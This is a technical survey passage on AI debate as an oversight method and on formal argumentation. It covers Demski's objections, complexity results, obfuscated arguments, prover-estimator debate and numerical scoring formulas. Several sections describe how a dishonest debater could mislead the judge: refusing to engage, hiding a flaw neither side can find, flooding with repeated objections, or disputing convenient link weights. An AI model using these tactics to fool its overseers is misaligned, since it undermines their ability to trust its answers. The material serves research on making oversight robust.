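Any error comes from evidence that the debaters had no time to present. If that evidence is equally strong on both sides, the judge reaches the right answer.

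Debate also does well when each feature matters at most half as much as the one before, even if a turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the true answer can vary by at most L, the error is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. For N = 100, that is less than a thousandth of L.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of the speakers and seeing whether the payoffs change. A large change suggests that the debate tracks the truth badly. The test would miss the failure with the ten checks, though, because the judge ends up at 3% whoever speaks first.

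Feature debate leaves out much of what happens in a real argument. The debaters can't lie about a feature or make general claims that a later turn might refute. Kovařík and Carey considered Dung's theory less relevant to their work because it takes the arguments as given, whereas they wanted to study how arguments relate to the world.

### Demski's objections and the replies

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski doubts that debaters will play the way the case for debate requires. A judge who sees only one line of argument has to trust the unchallenged claims, assuming that at least one debater is honest and would have challenged a false one. Early in training, that assumption may be wrong. Demski also suspects that almost any argument, even an honest one, has a reply that sounds convincing. If so, a losing debater in a zero-sum game should keep arguing, because whoever speaks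 last may win.

A dishonest debater may also avoid the other side's argument. In Demski's example, one player argues that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other replies that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5, and won't say which of the first player's steps is wrong. If the first player questions 2 + 3 = 6, the other can derive it from 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. In assumption-based argumentation terms, this defence never produces a finite tree. A ban on repetition wouldn't stop the regress, because each step is new.

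Demski proposed scoring every turn. A debater would gain one point for a convincing refutation and lose two for being refuted, so a debater with no honest reply would do better to concede. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that ordinary zero-sum scoring is enough if honest arguments eventually reach claims that the judge can check. The honest player breaks the answer into smaller claims, and the opponent must dispute one. This repeats until they reach a claim the judge can verify, so the honest player wins. If every argument has a convincing reply, Shah argued, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski's rule could even protect a liar, since the opponent might concede for fear of losing two points to a dishonest reply.

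Demski accepted that the new scoring rule would help only under strange assumptions. He hoped instead that convincing lies are harder to find than honest replies during training, but thought it would be difficult to become confident of this. He also pointed out that Shah's proof requires the opponent to dispute the honest player's claims, which the player who says 2 + 2 = 5 refuses to do. Shah answered that a protocol could explore both players' arguments in parallel, with twice the work.

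In the same discussion, someone who had worked on later debate rules suggested another remedy, in which each debater would commit to a whole argument tree and the opponent would then point to its weakest claim or to a branch that never ends. The player who says that 2 + 2 = 5 would have to show where the chain of sums stops. The commenter acknowledged that this may not work for very large trees, because debaters with limited computing power may be unable to find the flaw.

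## The computational cost of reaching a verdict

To reach a verdict on a dispute, the participants have to find the arguments, a judge has to decide whether each claim and attack is sound, and a person or program has to compute the verdict from the finished graph. Argumentation theorists have mostly studied how much computation the last step takes, which is little for most graphs that a debate would produce. Finding and judging arguments usually take far more work, and theorists of AI debate have concentrated on those steps.

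### How hard it is to compute a verdict

Complexity theorists group problems by how the work grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has such a proof.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems with two nested searches. One of its classes, Π₂ᵖ, covers questions of the form "for every x, is there a y that passes a quick check?"
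- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the number of nested searches can grow with the input.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for all the others. Theorists generally assume that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete problems and that Π₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

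Dvořák and Dunne's *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* collects the results for Dung's semantics. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether an argument belongs to at least one extension, or to all of them.

| Semantics | In some extension | In every extension |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

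Grounded semantics is easy to compute because the labelling procedure settles at least one argument in each round until it stops. Under preferred semantics, an admissible set containing an argument proves that some extension accepts that argument. A program can check such a set quickly, but finding one is hard. A graph of 100 arguments has about 10³⁰ sets of arguments, and a computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about 40 billion years to test them all.

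To show that an argument is missing from some preferred extension, a program has to find an admissible set without it and then confirm that no larger admissible set contains that set. Because of this second search, deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension is in Π₂ᵖ. Stable extensions don't need the second search, because a program can check directly whether a set attacks every argument outside it.

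### Writing a logic puzzle as an argument graph

The NP-completeness results depend on a way of turning logical formulas into argument graphs. Suppose a rota must satisfy two conditions: Ann or Bob is on call, and Ann or Bob is off duty. The graph has one argument for the whole formula, one objection for each condition, and one argument for each possible fact:

```
F: "the rota satisfies both conditions"
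├── C1 attacks F: "nobody is on call"
│   ├── "Ann is on call" attacks C1
│   └── "Bob is on call" attacks C1
└── C2 attacks F: "nobody is off duty"
    ├── "Ann is off duty" attacks C2
    └── "Bob is off duty" attacks C2
```

"Ann is on call" and "Ann is off duty" also attack each other, and so do the two arguments about Bob. An extension that contains F must defeat both C1 and C2 without putting anyone both on call and off duty. One such extension contains F, "Ann is on call" and "Bob is off duty", and these two assignments solve the puzzle.

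The same translation works for any formula of this kind, however many people and conditions it involves. A fast method for finding extensions would therefore also quickly decide whether such formulas can be true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The difficulty comes from the mutual attacks, because without them the graph would be a tree and there would be nothing to choose.

### Graphs that are easier or harder

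If the attacks form no cycle, all the semantics in the table give the same answer, which the grounded procedure can compute. If the attacks form a tree, a program can start at the leaves and label each argument once.

Some graphs with cycles are easy too. Dvořák and Dunne describe a fast method for bipartite graphs, whose arguments form two groups with no attacks inside either group. The program starts with one group and repeatedly removes every argument that the remaining ones fail to defend, until nothing changes. Every argument left belongs to some preferred extension. A debate has this structure whenever neither side attacks its own arguments, even if the attacks between the sides form cycles. But a single argument that both groups attack can make the problem NP-complete again.

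A nearly acyclic graph is also manageable. If removing k arguments would break every cycle, a program can try all 3ᵏ ways of labelling those arguments in, out or undecided, and work out the other labels each time. For five arguments, that means 243 attempts. Similarly, the time needed to evaluate a graph grows only polynomially with its size if its treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, stays below a fixed bound.

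Uncertainty about the graph itself makes the problem harder. Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues study graphs in which some arguments or attacks may not exist in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*. Ten uncertain attacks give 1,024 possible graphs. Deciding whether an argument is in the grounded extension of at least one possible graph is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is in the grounded extension of all of them is coNP-complete. Under preferred semantics, deciding whether at least one possible graph has the argument in all its extensions is a problem at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy.

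This matters for debates like the login dispute, where two analysts could draw a link differently. On a tree, this uncertainty adds little computation because each uncertain link affects only one branch. A program can work out the possible labels for each branch separately and combine them as it moves up the tree.

If the number of arguments is unlimited, there may be no general method for reaching a verdict. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) considers infinite graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers. In these graphs, a program can eventually confirm that an argument is in the grounded extension, but no program can always tell when one is not.

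### What the solver competitions show

These results describe the worst case, and programs often do better on actual graphs. Developers have compared their programs since 2015 in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). Many entrants translate the graph into a logical formula and pass it to a general-purpose solver. Baumeister and colleagues found that this approach also works well for graphs with uncertain parts.

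The first competition, in 2015, had 18 entrants. According to Dvořák and Dunne, tasks under preferred semantics were significantly harder than those under stable or complete semantics, as theory suggests. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (Gaggl, Linsbichler and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2017 event, which had 24 tasks and stricter scoring. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost five, whereas wrong answers in 2015 lost no points.

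Several programs now perform about equally well. ICCMA's *Results and Data* ranks six entrants in the 2025 contest on the task of deciding whether an argument belongs to some complete extension. Lower scores are better, and the top three entrants scored 88.2, 89.4 and 93.6, while the last scored 510.7.

The organisers of the 2017 competition chose graphs partly for their difficulty, and most debates would produce much simpler ones. The competitions also start from a finished graph whose arguments have no content, so their results don't show how much work it takes to find or judge arguments.

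### Judging the whole tree or a single line

If every claim in a debate has three rebuttals and the tree goes four levels below the root, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. A computer can label them almost instantly, but only after a judge has decided whether each claim and attack is sound. At five minutes per node, the judging would take about ten hours. Judging a single line from the root to a leaf, which has five nodes, would take 25 minutes.

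The difference in size between the full tree and a single line grows quickly with depth. With eight levels below the root, the tree has 9,841 nodes and a single line has nine. The judge doesn't always need the whole tree, since a winning strategy that proves the root acceptable covers all the objections but only one reply to each. In the four-level tree, such a strategy has 25 nodes. But strategies also grow exponentially with depth, so AI debate shows the judge only one line.

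The best-known theoretical result about debate is that optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. The 2018 proposal showed this, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write it as DEBATE = PSPACE in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the answer is yes, the first debater has a winning statement at every turn, so the line that the judge sees ends in a win for that debater.

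Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could work out the winner by trying every line of argument in turn. This might be extremely slow, but the computer would only need enough memory for one line at a time.

The PSPACE result reduces the judge's work by assuming that the debaters can find the best arguments, however much computation that takes. It doesn't involve evaluating an argument graph. In the 121-node tree, the critic has to know which of the three branches contains the flaw, and in the worst case may have to search all three. Chen and colleagues add that debate assumes two equally able debaters with the right incentives, one of whom tells the truth.

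### Flaws that neither debater can find

A dishonest debater can exploit the amount of computation needed to find arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that there is a mistake somewhere, but neither can locate it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To tell which range contains a factor, he would have to find one, and there is no known efficient way to do that.

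In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob could always name the half of the range where Alice's count was wrong. That worked because the theory assumes he has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose in earlier experiments as well as in theory.

Checking a few leaves at random doesn't help much. If one of the 81 leaves in the example tree is false and nobody knows which, the judge has to check 77 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. An argument graph doesn't help either, because Bob can't say which claim to attack. The false claim therefore has no attackers, and every semantics in the table accepts it. A general objection that "one of these claims must be wrong" would work equally well against a long, honest argument.

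An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making debaters write out the entire argument in a form that a person could check, so it only works for arguments short enough to write out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things needed before debate could support a case that an AI system is safe.

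### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires Bob to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into a small number of subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

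Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, and the amount grows with the size of the error. The protocol compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply, except in the last round, when it compares his estimate with the human judgement.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice calls one of his estimates too low, she wins a little nine times out of ten and loses a lot the tenth time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can therefore defend himself by being honest about his uncertainty.

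Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, knows the answers to her subclaims and has a sufficiently stable argument, she can secure a certain minimum reward against any opponent. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward over many questions below that level without needing much more computation than she uses. Bob's strategy can depend on hers, and the theory assumes that he can draw on the same abilities as Alice.

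A number ρ measures an argument's stability. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion is wrong is at most ρ × ε. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is about 4 regardless of the number of studies. If the conclusion needs every one of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q. An argument can therefore be stable when it rests on separate reasons, but it is fragile when it needs a long list of premises to all be true. The 2025 version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which the researchers corrected in July 2026.

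The guarantees may be hard to use in practice. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The minimum reward for an honest Alice is also small. With ρ = 4 and four levels, it is 1/1,024, so training would have to detect very small differences in reward. UK AISI lists reducing Bob's computation as an open problem. It also asks whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments, which prover-estimator debate omits.

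In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but nobody knows how often there is. In the comments, Beth Barnes, who worked on the OpenAI experiments, praised the mathematics but said that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples of obfuscated arguments. She wanted a way to distinguish them from honest arguments that are long and fragile, but the protocol rejects both. Irving agreed that obfuscated arguments remain a problem and hoped for more experiments with people.

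### The best possible protocol, under one assumption

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the process repeats.

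For example, Alice argues that most of 99 papers support a statistical method by claiming that 66 of them do. If the method really lacks majority support, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be false. Bob therefore has about a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about the papers. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false answer could change the result, and Bob could reject her argument as too sensitive.

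With d levels, a single run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false answer, so the number of runs needed is roughly proportional to ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and four levels, about 770 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. Splitting every claim into 99 parts over four levels would produce a tree with 96 million leaves.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each individual question. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier. The protocol still requires that Alice can find a stable argument and answer its subclaims, that both sides accept the rule that combines the answers, and that the final human judgement is correct.

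The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, with access to a person's answers but not to how the person reaches them. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every step, a checker needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ, even with the full tree and an honest Bob.

Chen and colleagues reach a related conclusion without a second debater. Their verifier can check one AI system's work with a few questions if a small share of wrong human answers wouldn't change the result. Earlier researchers had proved that some computations can't be checked this way, because their results depend on every answer being right.

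These protocols need a record of which subclaims support each claim and how they combine. An argument graph can provide one, but a free-text transcript does not. The rule for combining subclaims also affects how much computation a verdict takes. Under Dung's rule, an argument with three attackers is in only if all three are out, so ρ is 3. To show that an argument is out, Alice needs only one attacker that is in, so ρ is 1. These values alternate in the 121-node tree, where Bob's random choices would expose a false verdict at least one time in nine. With ten rebuttals per claim, that minimum falls to one in a hundred. A rule that let several good reasons outweigh one doubtful objection could be less sensitive, but someone would have to decide how much each reason counts.

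## Numerical strength: gradual, weighted and probabilistic methods

Gradual semantics give each argument a numerical strength, usually between 0 and 1, instead of marking it accepted or rejected, so several good reasons can outweigh one doubtful objection. The graph they evaluate, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, consists of a set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a function τ that gives each argument a base score, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account.

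In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) showed that the formulas proposed until then work in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number. An influence function then uses that number to raise or lower the argument's base score.

### The DF-QuAD formula

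Antonio Rago and colleagues published DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) in 2016. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives it in its original form. It first combines the attackers' strengths, x₁ to xₖ, into an attacking force:

v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₖ)

The supporting force v⁺ comes from the supporters in the same way, and a force with no arguments behind it is 0. Two attackers at 0.5 have a force of 0.75, and no number of attackers can have a force above 1. The second step compares the two forces:

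```
strength = τ                          if v⁻ = v⁺
strength = τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺))        if v⁻ > v⁺
strength = τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻)    if v⁺ > v⁻
```

If the attackers are stronger, the claim's score falls below its base score by the gap between the two sides' strengths multiplied by the base score. If the supporters are stronger, the score rises by the gap multiplied by the distance from the base score to 1.

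Suppose every argument in the patch dispute has a base score of 0.5. E has no attackers and stays at 0.5. D falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which leaves C at 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. On the other branch, B stays at 0.5 and A falls to 0.25. The combined strength of the attacks on R from A and C is 1 − (0.75 × 0.625) = 0.531, so R scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.531) = 0.234.

*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) treats a dialogue as a sequence of graphs, each made by changing the previous one. The table shows the patch dispute this way, with one argument added at each step.

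| Latest argument | R under the in/out rule | R under DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| R | In | 0.500 |
| A | Out | 0.250 |
| B | In | 0.375 |
| C | Out | 0.188 |
| D | In | 0.281 |
| E | Out | 0.234 |

Each argument moves R's score in the expected direction, but the score never gets back to 0.5. A judge who accepts claims that score at least 0.5 would therefore reject R after D is added, whereas the in/out rule accepts it. Attacks alone cannot raise a claim's score above its base score. B weakens A but leaves it with a strength of 0.25, which still counts against R. Under DF-QuAD, only a reply with a strength of 1 cancels an objection completely.

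Now suppose the defender supports R with the argument that a trial run of the patch caused no faults, and this argument also has a base score of 0.5. R then scores 0.484 with E and 0.531 without it, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same verdicts as the in/out rule. The match depends on the base scores. If the supporting argument had a base score of 0.4, R would score below 0.5 with or without E.

### Rival formulas and rival verdicts

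Nico Potyka introduced the quadratic energy formula in 2018. In the form given by *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), an argument's energy is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths, and its final strength is:

```
strength = τ + (1 − τ) × h(energy) − τ × h(−energy)
h(x)     = x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise
```

Only one of the two h terms can be above zero, so the claim moves either towards 1 or towards 0. Small imbalances have little effect because they are squared. A single attacker at 0.1 lowers a claim by 1% of its base score under quadratic energy and by 10% under DF-QuAD. In the carbon tax debate that Alfano and colleagues use as an example, a claim with a base score of 0.7 has an attacker at 0.6 and a supporter at 0.8. Quadratic energy raises the claim to 0.712, while DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.76.

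The restricted Euler-based formula, by Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim, uses the same energy but a different second step:

strength = 1 − (1 − τ²) / (1 + τ × e^energy)

Another formula counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, then applies DF-QuAD's second step to the difference between their scores. The table gives R's score under all four formulas, with every base score at 0.5.

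| Formula | With E | Without E | With E and a supporter of R | With a supporter of R, without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.234 | 0.281 | 0.484 | 0.531 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.451 | 0.459 |
| Restricted Euler | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.444 | 0.446 |
| Strongest only | 0.313 | 0.375 | 0.563 | 0.625 |

Once R has a supporter, the formulas give different verdicts. With a cut-off of 0.5, R passes under DF-QuAD only if E is missing. With or without E, R fails under quadratic energy and restricted Euler and passes under the strongest-only formula. E determines the outcome of the debate under the in/out rule but changes the restricted Euler score by less than 0.002.

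Methods can also agree on the direction of a verdict but differ widely in the score. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, use a debate about AI and jobs in which a claim starting at 0.5 has one strong attacker (0.9) and two weak supporters (0.1 and 0.2). Three methods all lower its score, to 0.41 under restricted Euler, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.19 under DF-QuAD.

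### Repetition and flooding

Under DF-QuAD, one unanswered attacker with a strength of 0.5 lowers a claim from 0.5 to 0.25. If the critic posts the same objection twice, the claim falls to 0.125. Under quadratic energy, the claim falls to 0.4 with one copy and 0.25 with two. Under the in/out rule, the second copy has no effect because the first has already defeated the claim. Objections are easily repeated when many people add to the same tree, but in AI debate a debater could also repeat them on purpose.

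Multiple objections can sharply lower a claim's score even if they are weak and not identical. Under DF-QuAD, ten unanswered objections at 0.1 lower a claim from 0.5 to 0.174, which is further than one objection at 0.5 would lower it. Answering the objections restores only part of the score. If the critic raises ten objections at 0.5 and the defender answers each with a reply at 0.5, the claim scores 0.028, although Dung's rule would accept it. Even with replies at 0.9, it would reach only 0.299.

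One defence is to merge duplicates before computing the scores, which requires a test for whether two arguments are the same. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) treats two arguments as equivalent if they rule out the same combinations of beliefs. By this test, "if the payment module is untested, the patch is unsafe" is equivalent to "if the patch is safe, the payment module is tested". The test works for logical formulas, but objections in ordinary language often overlap only partly. Alfano and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Amgoud and others on scoring formulas that account for similarity between arguments.

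A protocol could instead cap the number of objections, which would force debaters to choose their best ones. Some formulas themselves limit how far objections can lower a claim's score. Restricted Euler never lowers the score below the square of the claim's base score, so a claim that starts at 0.5 stays above 0.25 however many attackers it has. But this limit also protects a false claim against a large number of sound objections.

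If only the strongest attacker counts, repeating an objection has no effect. The ten objections at 0.1 would then lower the claim only to 0.45. But a critic who finds two independent faults gets credit for only one. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) compares a formula of this kind with one that gives the number of attackers priority over their quality. The second formula would reward flooding.

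Mossakowski and Neuhaus also discuss formulas with negative strengths, under which a bad attack helps its target. In their example, someone opposes a higher minimum wage by arguing that poverty is God's punishment for sinners. If the audience finds this completely unacceptable, the attack raises the proposal's score. Such a rule would make it risky for debaters to pad a case with poor objections, but the protocol would also have to stop them from planting bad attacks on their own claims.

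A cap is the simplest of these defences for AI debate because nobody has to decide which objections are similar. It also limits how much the judge has to read.

### Principles for comparing formulas

Researchers compare formulas by checking them against general principles. Alfano and colleagues list twelve, and the table shows five of them.

| Principle | Meaning | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Restricted Euler |
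|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutrality | An argument with a strength of 0 has no effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | Extra attack always lowers a score, and extra support always raises it, unless the score is already at its limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duality | Attack and support have equal and opposite effects | Yes | Yes | No |
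| Open-mindedness | Enough evidence can bring any score as close as we like to 0 or 1 | No | Yes | No |

DF-QuAD fails strict monotonicity because the combined force of a claim's attackers, or of its supporters, can't exceed 1. Once a claim has an attacker and a supporter that each have a strength of 1, further arguments on either side don't change the claim's strength.

Duality matters in a debate because the verdict shouldn't depend on how someone words the question. Suppose the root is instead "the patch is not safe to deploy", so that A and C support it. DF-QuAD gives this claim 0.766 and R 0.234, which add up to exactly 1. Restricted Euler gives them 0.656 and 0.381, which add up to more than 1.

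Not every system satisfies stability. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a formula that gives an argument with no links a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. As a result, adding or removing an argument can matter more than modestly changing its base score.

Quadratic energy satisfies all twelve principles, but Alfano and colleagues criticize it because it depends only on the difference between attack and support. If a claim and its two attackers all have a base score of 1, the claim ends at 0.2. It also ends at 0.2 with 1,002 such attackers and 1,000 equally strong supporters, although the two sides are then almost even. One of their own formulas also depends on the total amount of argument, and it gives the claim 0.9 with seven attackers and five supporters.

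Mossakowski and Neuhaus doubt that everyone will ever agree on one formula, because some principles reflect philosophical choices. A debate protocol should therefore fix its formula before the debate starts, so that nobody can decide the winner by choosing the formula afterwards.

### Graphs with cycles

If a graph has no cycles, a program can compute every strength in a single pass from the leaves to the root. If it has cycles, the program starts from the base scores and recalculates all the strengths until they stop changing. If the two opposed arguments in the Nixon diamond both have a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD takes their strengths to 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and eventually one-third. If both base scores are 1, the strengths alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

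Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no formula based on adding up strengths makes them settle on every graph, whereas some formulas that count only the strongest attacker and supporter do. Potyka (2018) notes in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* that reducing the influence of attackers and supporters makes it easier to guarantee that the strengths will settle, but keeps them closer to the base scores.

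Potyka avoids this trade-off by moving each strength continuously towards the value that the formula gives it, instead of all at once. In the Nixon diamond with base scores of 1, both arguments then settle at 0.5. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018) presents quadratic energy in this form. According to *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), the method has worked in every known case where the ordinary calculation failed to settle.

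Tests on artificial graphs show how often the problem arises. Alfano and colleagues' formulas reached stable results for at least 95% of their test graphs. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, scored assumptions directly and got stable results in 90% of cases, compared with about 70% when they scored whole arguments. The problem doesn't arise in a debate where new arguments can attack or support only earlier ones.

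### Link weights and challenges to a score

An objection can be true but barely relevant. Yin and colleagues handle this by giving each link a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplying the attacker's or supporter's strength by it. If the judge is 90% confident that the payment module is untested but thinks this hardly matters, C could have a strength of 0.9 and its link to R a weight of 0.2. C would then attack R with an effective strength of 0.18.

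Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested whether this separation helps. They used DF-QuAD to predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions, with language models supplying the scores. The predictions were correct 78.41% of the time with separate scores for arguments and links, compared with 76.72% with a single combined score. Setting the root's base score to a neutral 0.5, instead of using a model's own prediction, reduced accuracy to 74.75%, so the root's base score mattered more than the link weights. Most of these outcomes were decisions by an audience, a court or a group of users, so the results don't show how well the method finds the truth.

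One of their debates was about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The side in favour won, and the graph predicted this correctly with a score of 0.5261. When Han and colleagues set the weights of two rebuttals to zero, the score fell to 0.4918 and the prediction changed.

Link weights also give people a way to contest a result. Yin and colleagues ask which changes to the weights would give a claim a desired score. Their method calculates how sensitive the score is to each weight and adjusts the weights step by step until the claim reaches the target. In the patch dispute with a supporter of R, the claim scores 0.484, just below the cut-off. Any one of these changes would bring it up to 0.5:

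| Link | Weight now | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| C attacks R | 1 | 0.89 |
| A attacks R | 1 | 0.80 |
| E attacks D | 1 | 0.67 |

The verdict is most sensitive to C's attack on R, so a judge should examine that attack most closely. But a losing debater could use the same calculation to find the most convenient weight to dispute, so debaters should have to give a reason for any new weight they propose.

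On a tree, raising one argument's base score can only push the root's strength in one direction. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) points out that when an argument can reach the root by several routes, a small increase in its base score can help the root claim while a slightly larger one hurts it, even in a graph without cycles.

### A budget for ignoring attacks

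Another method keeps Dung's in/out verdicts but gives each attack a weight. *ConArg* (2012) explains that a reasoner with an inconsistency budget β may disregard attacks whose total weight is at most β. A budget of 0 gives Dung's original theory.

Suppose E's attack on D has a weight of 2 and every other attack in the patch dispute has a weight of 5. R is out with a budget of 1, but a budget of 2 allows the judge to ignore E's attack, which puts D in, C out and R in. The smallest budget that lets R in therefore measures how close the defender came to winning. Even with a budget of 2, the judge may choose to keep E's attack, and R then stays out. The protocol therefore has to specify whether R must be acceptable under at least one permitted choice or under all of them.

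A budget can also produce a verdict where Dung's theory has none. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) gives an example in which three arguments attack each other in a circle, as the three witnesses did. One attack weighs 4, and the other two together weigh 3. With a budget of 3, a reasoner can't drop the heaviest attack but can drop the two lighter ones and reach a stable extension.

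This flexibility makes even the grounded verdict hard to compute. *ConArg* reports that it is NP-complete to decide whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension after at least one permitted choice of attacks to ignore. Deciding whether it belongs after every permitted choice is coNP-complete.

### Two meanings of probability

A probability in an argument graph can mean the chance that an argument or attack belongs in the graph, or how strongly someone believes an argument that is certainly there. *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022), following Anthony Hunter, calls the first the constellations approach and the second the epistemic approach.

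Li, Oren and Norman developed the constellations approach in 2011. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that B attacks A, 60% sure that E attacks D, and certain about the rest of the patch graph. There are then four possible graphs, and applying the in/out rule to each gives a verdict.

| B attacks A | E attacks D | Probability | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.54 | Out |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | In |
| No | Yes | 0.06 | Out |
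| No | No | 0.04 | Out |

R is in with probability 0.36. The calculation assumes that the two doubts are independent. This simplification is common, and *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) adopts it for most of its work. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) discusses the limits of assuming independence. If both attacks depended on the same engineer's account of the patch, they might be right or wrong together, and R's probability could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.40. Alfano and colleagues consider gradual formulas to need much less computation, because they don't require going through every possible graph.

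In the epistemic approach, the graph is fixed. If the judge's degree of belief in E is 0.8, and beliefs in an argument and its attacker may not add up to more than 1, the judge's belief in D can be at most 0.2. This leaves belief in C and R open, since C might be false for some other reason. *smProbLog* (2023) describes earlier work on "epistemic graphs", which studies all the sets of beliefs that fit a graph and its constraints. DF-QuAD, by contrast, gives each argument a single number.

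*Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) suggests the constellations approach when one person doesn't know which arguments another is aware of. In a recorded debate, everyone knows which arguments the debaters made, but the links between them can still be uncertain. In the login dispute, a judge might be 70% sure that the remark about the original check supports the engineer's review, in which case the claim that the patch is safe stands with a probability of 0.7. The epistemic approach suits a judge who accepts the graph but doubts E.

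### Where base scores come from

Every gradual formula needs base scores. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) lists sources that researchers have used, including experts, fixed criteria, users' votes and film critics' ratings. Potyka suggests using the reputation of an argument's source, or the number of likes it receives on social media. Language models can also supply base scores, for example by reporting their confidence in each argument. *ARGORA* averages separate ratings for relevance, evidence and logic, and avoids scores of exactly 0 or 1 because extreme values can leave the links with little effect.

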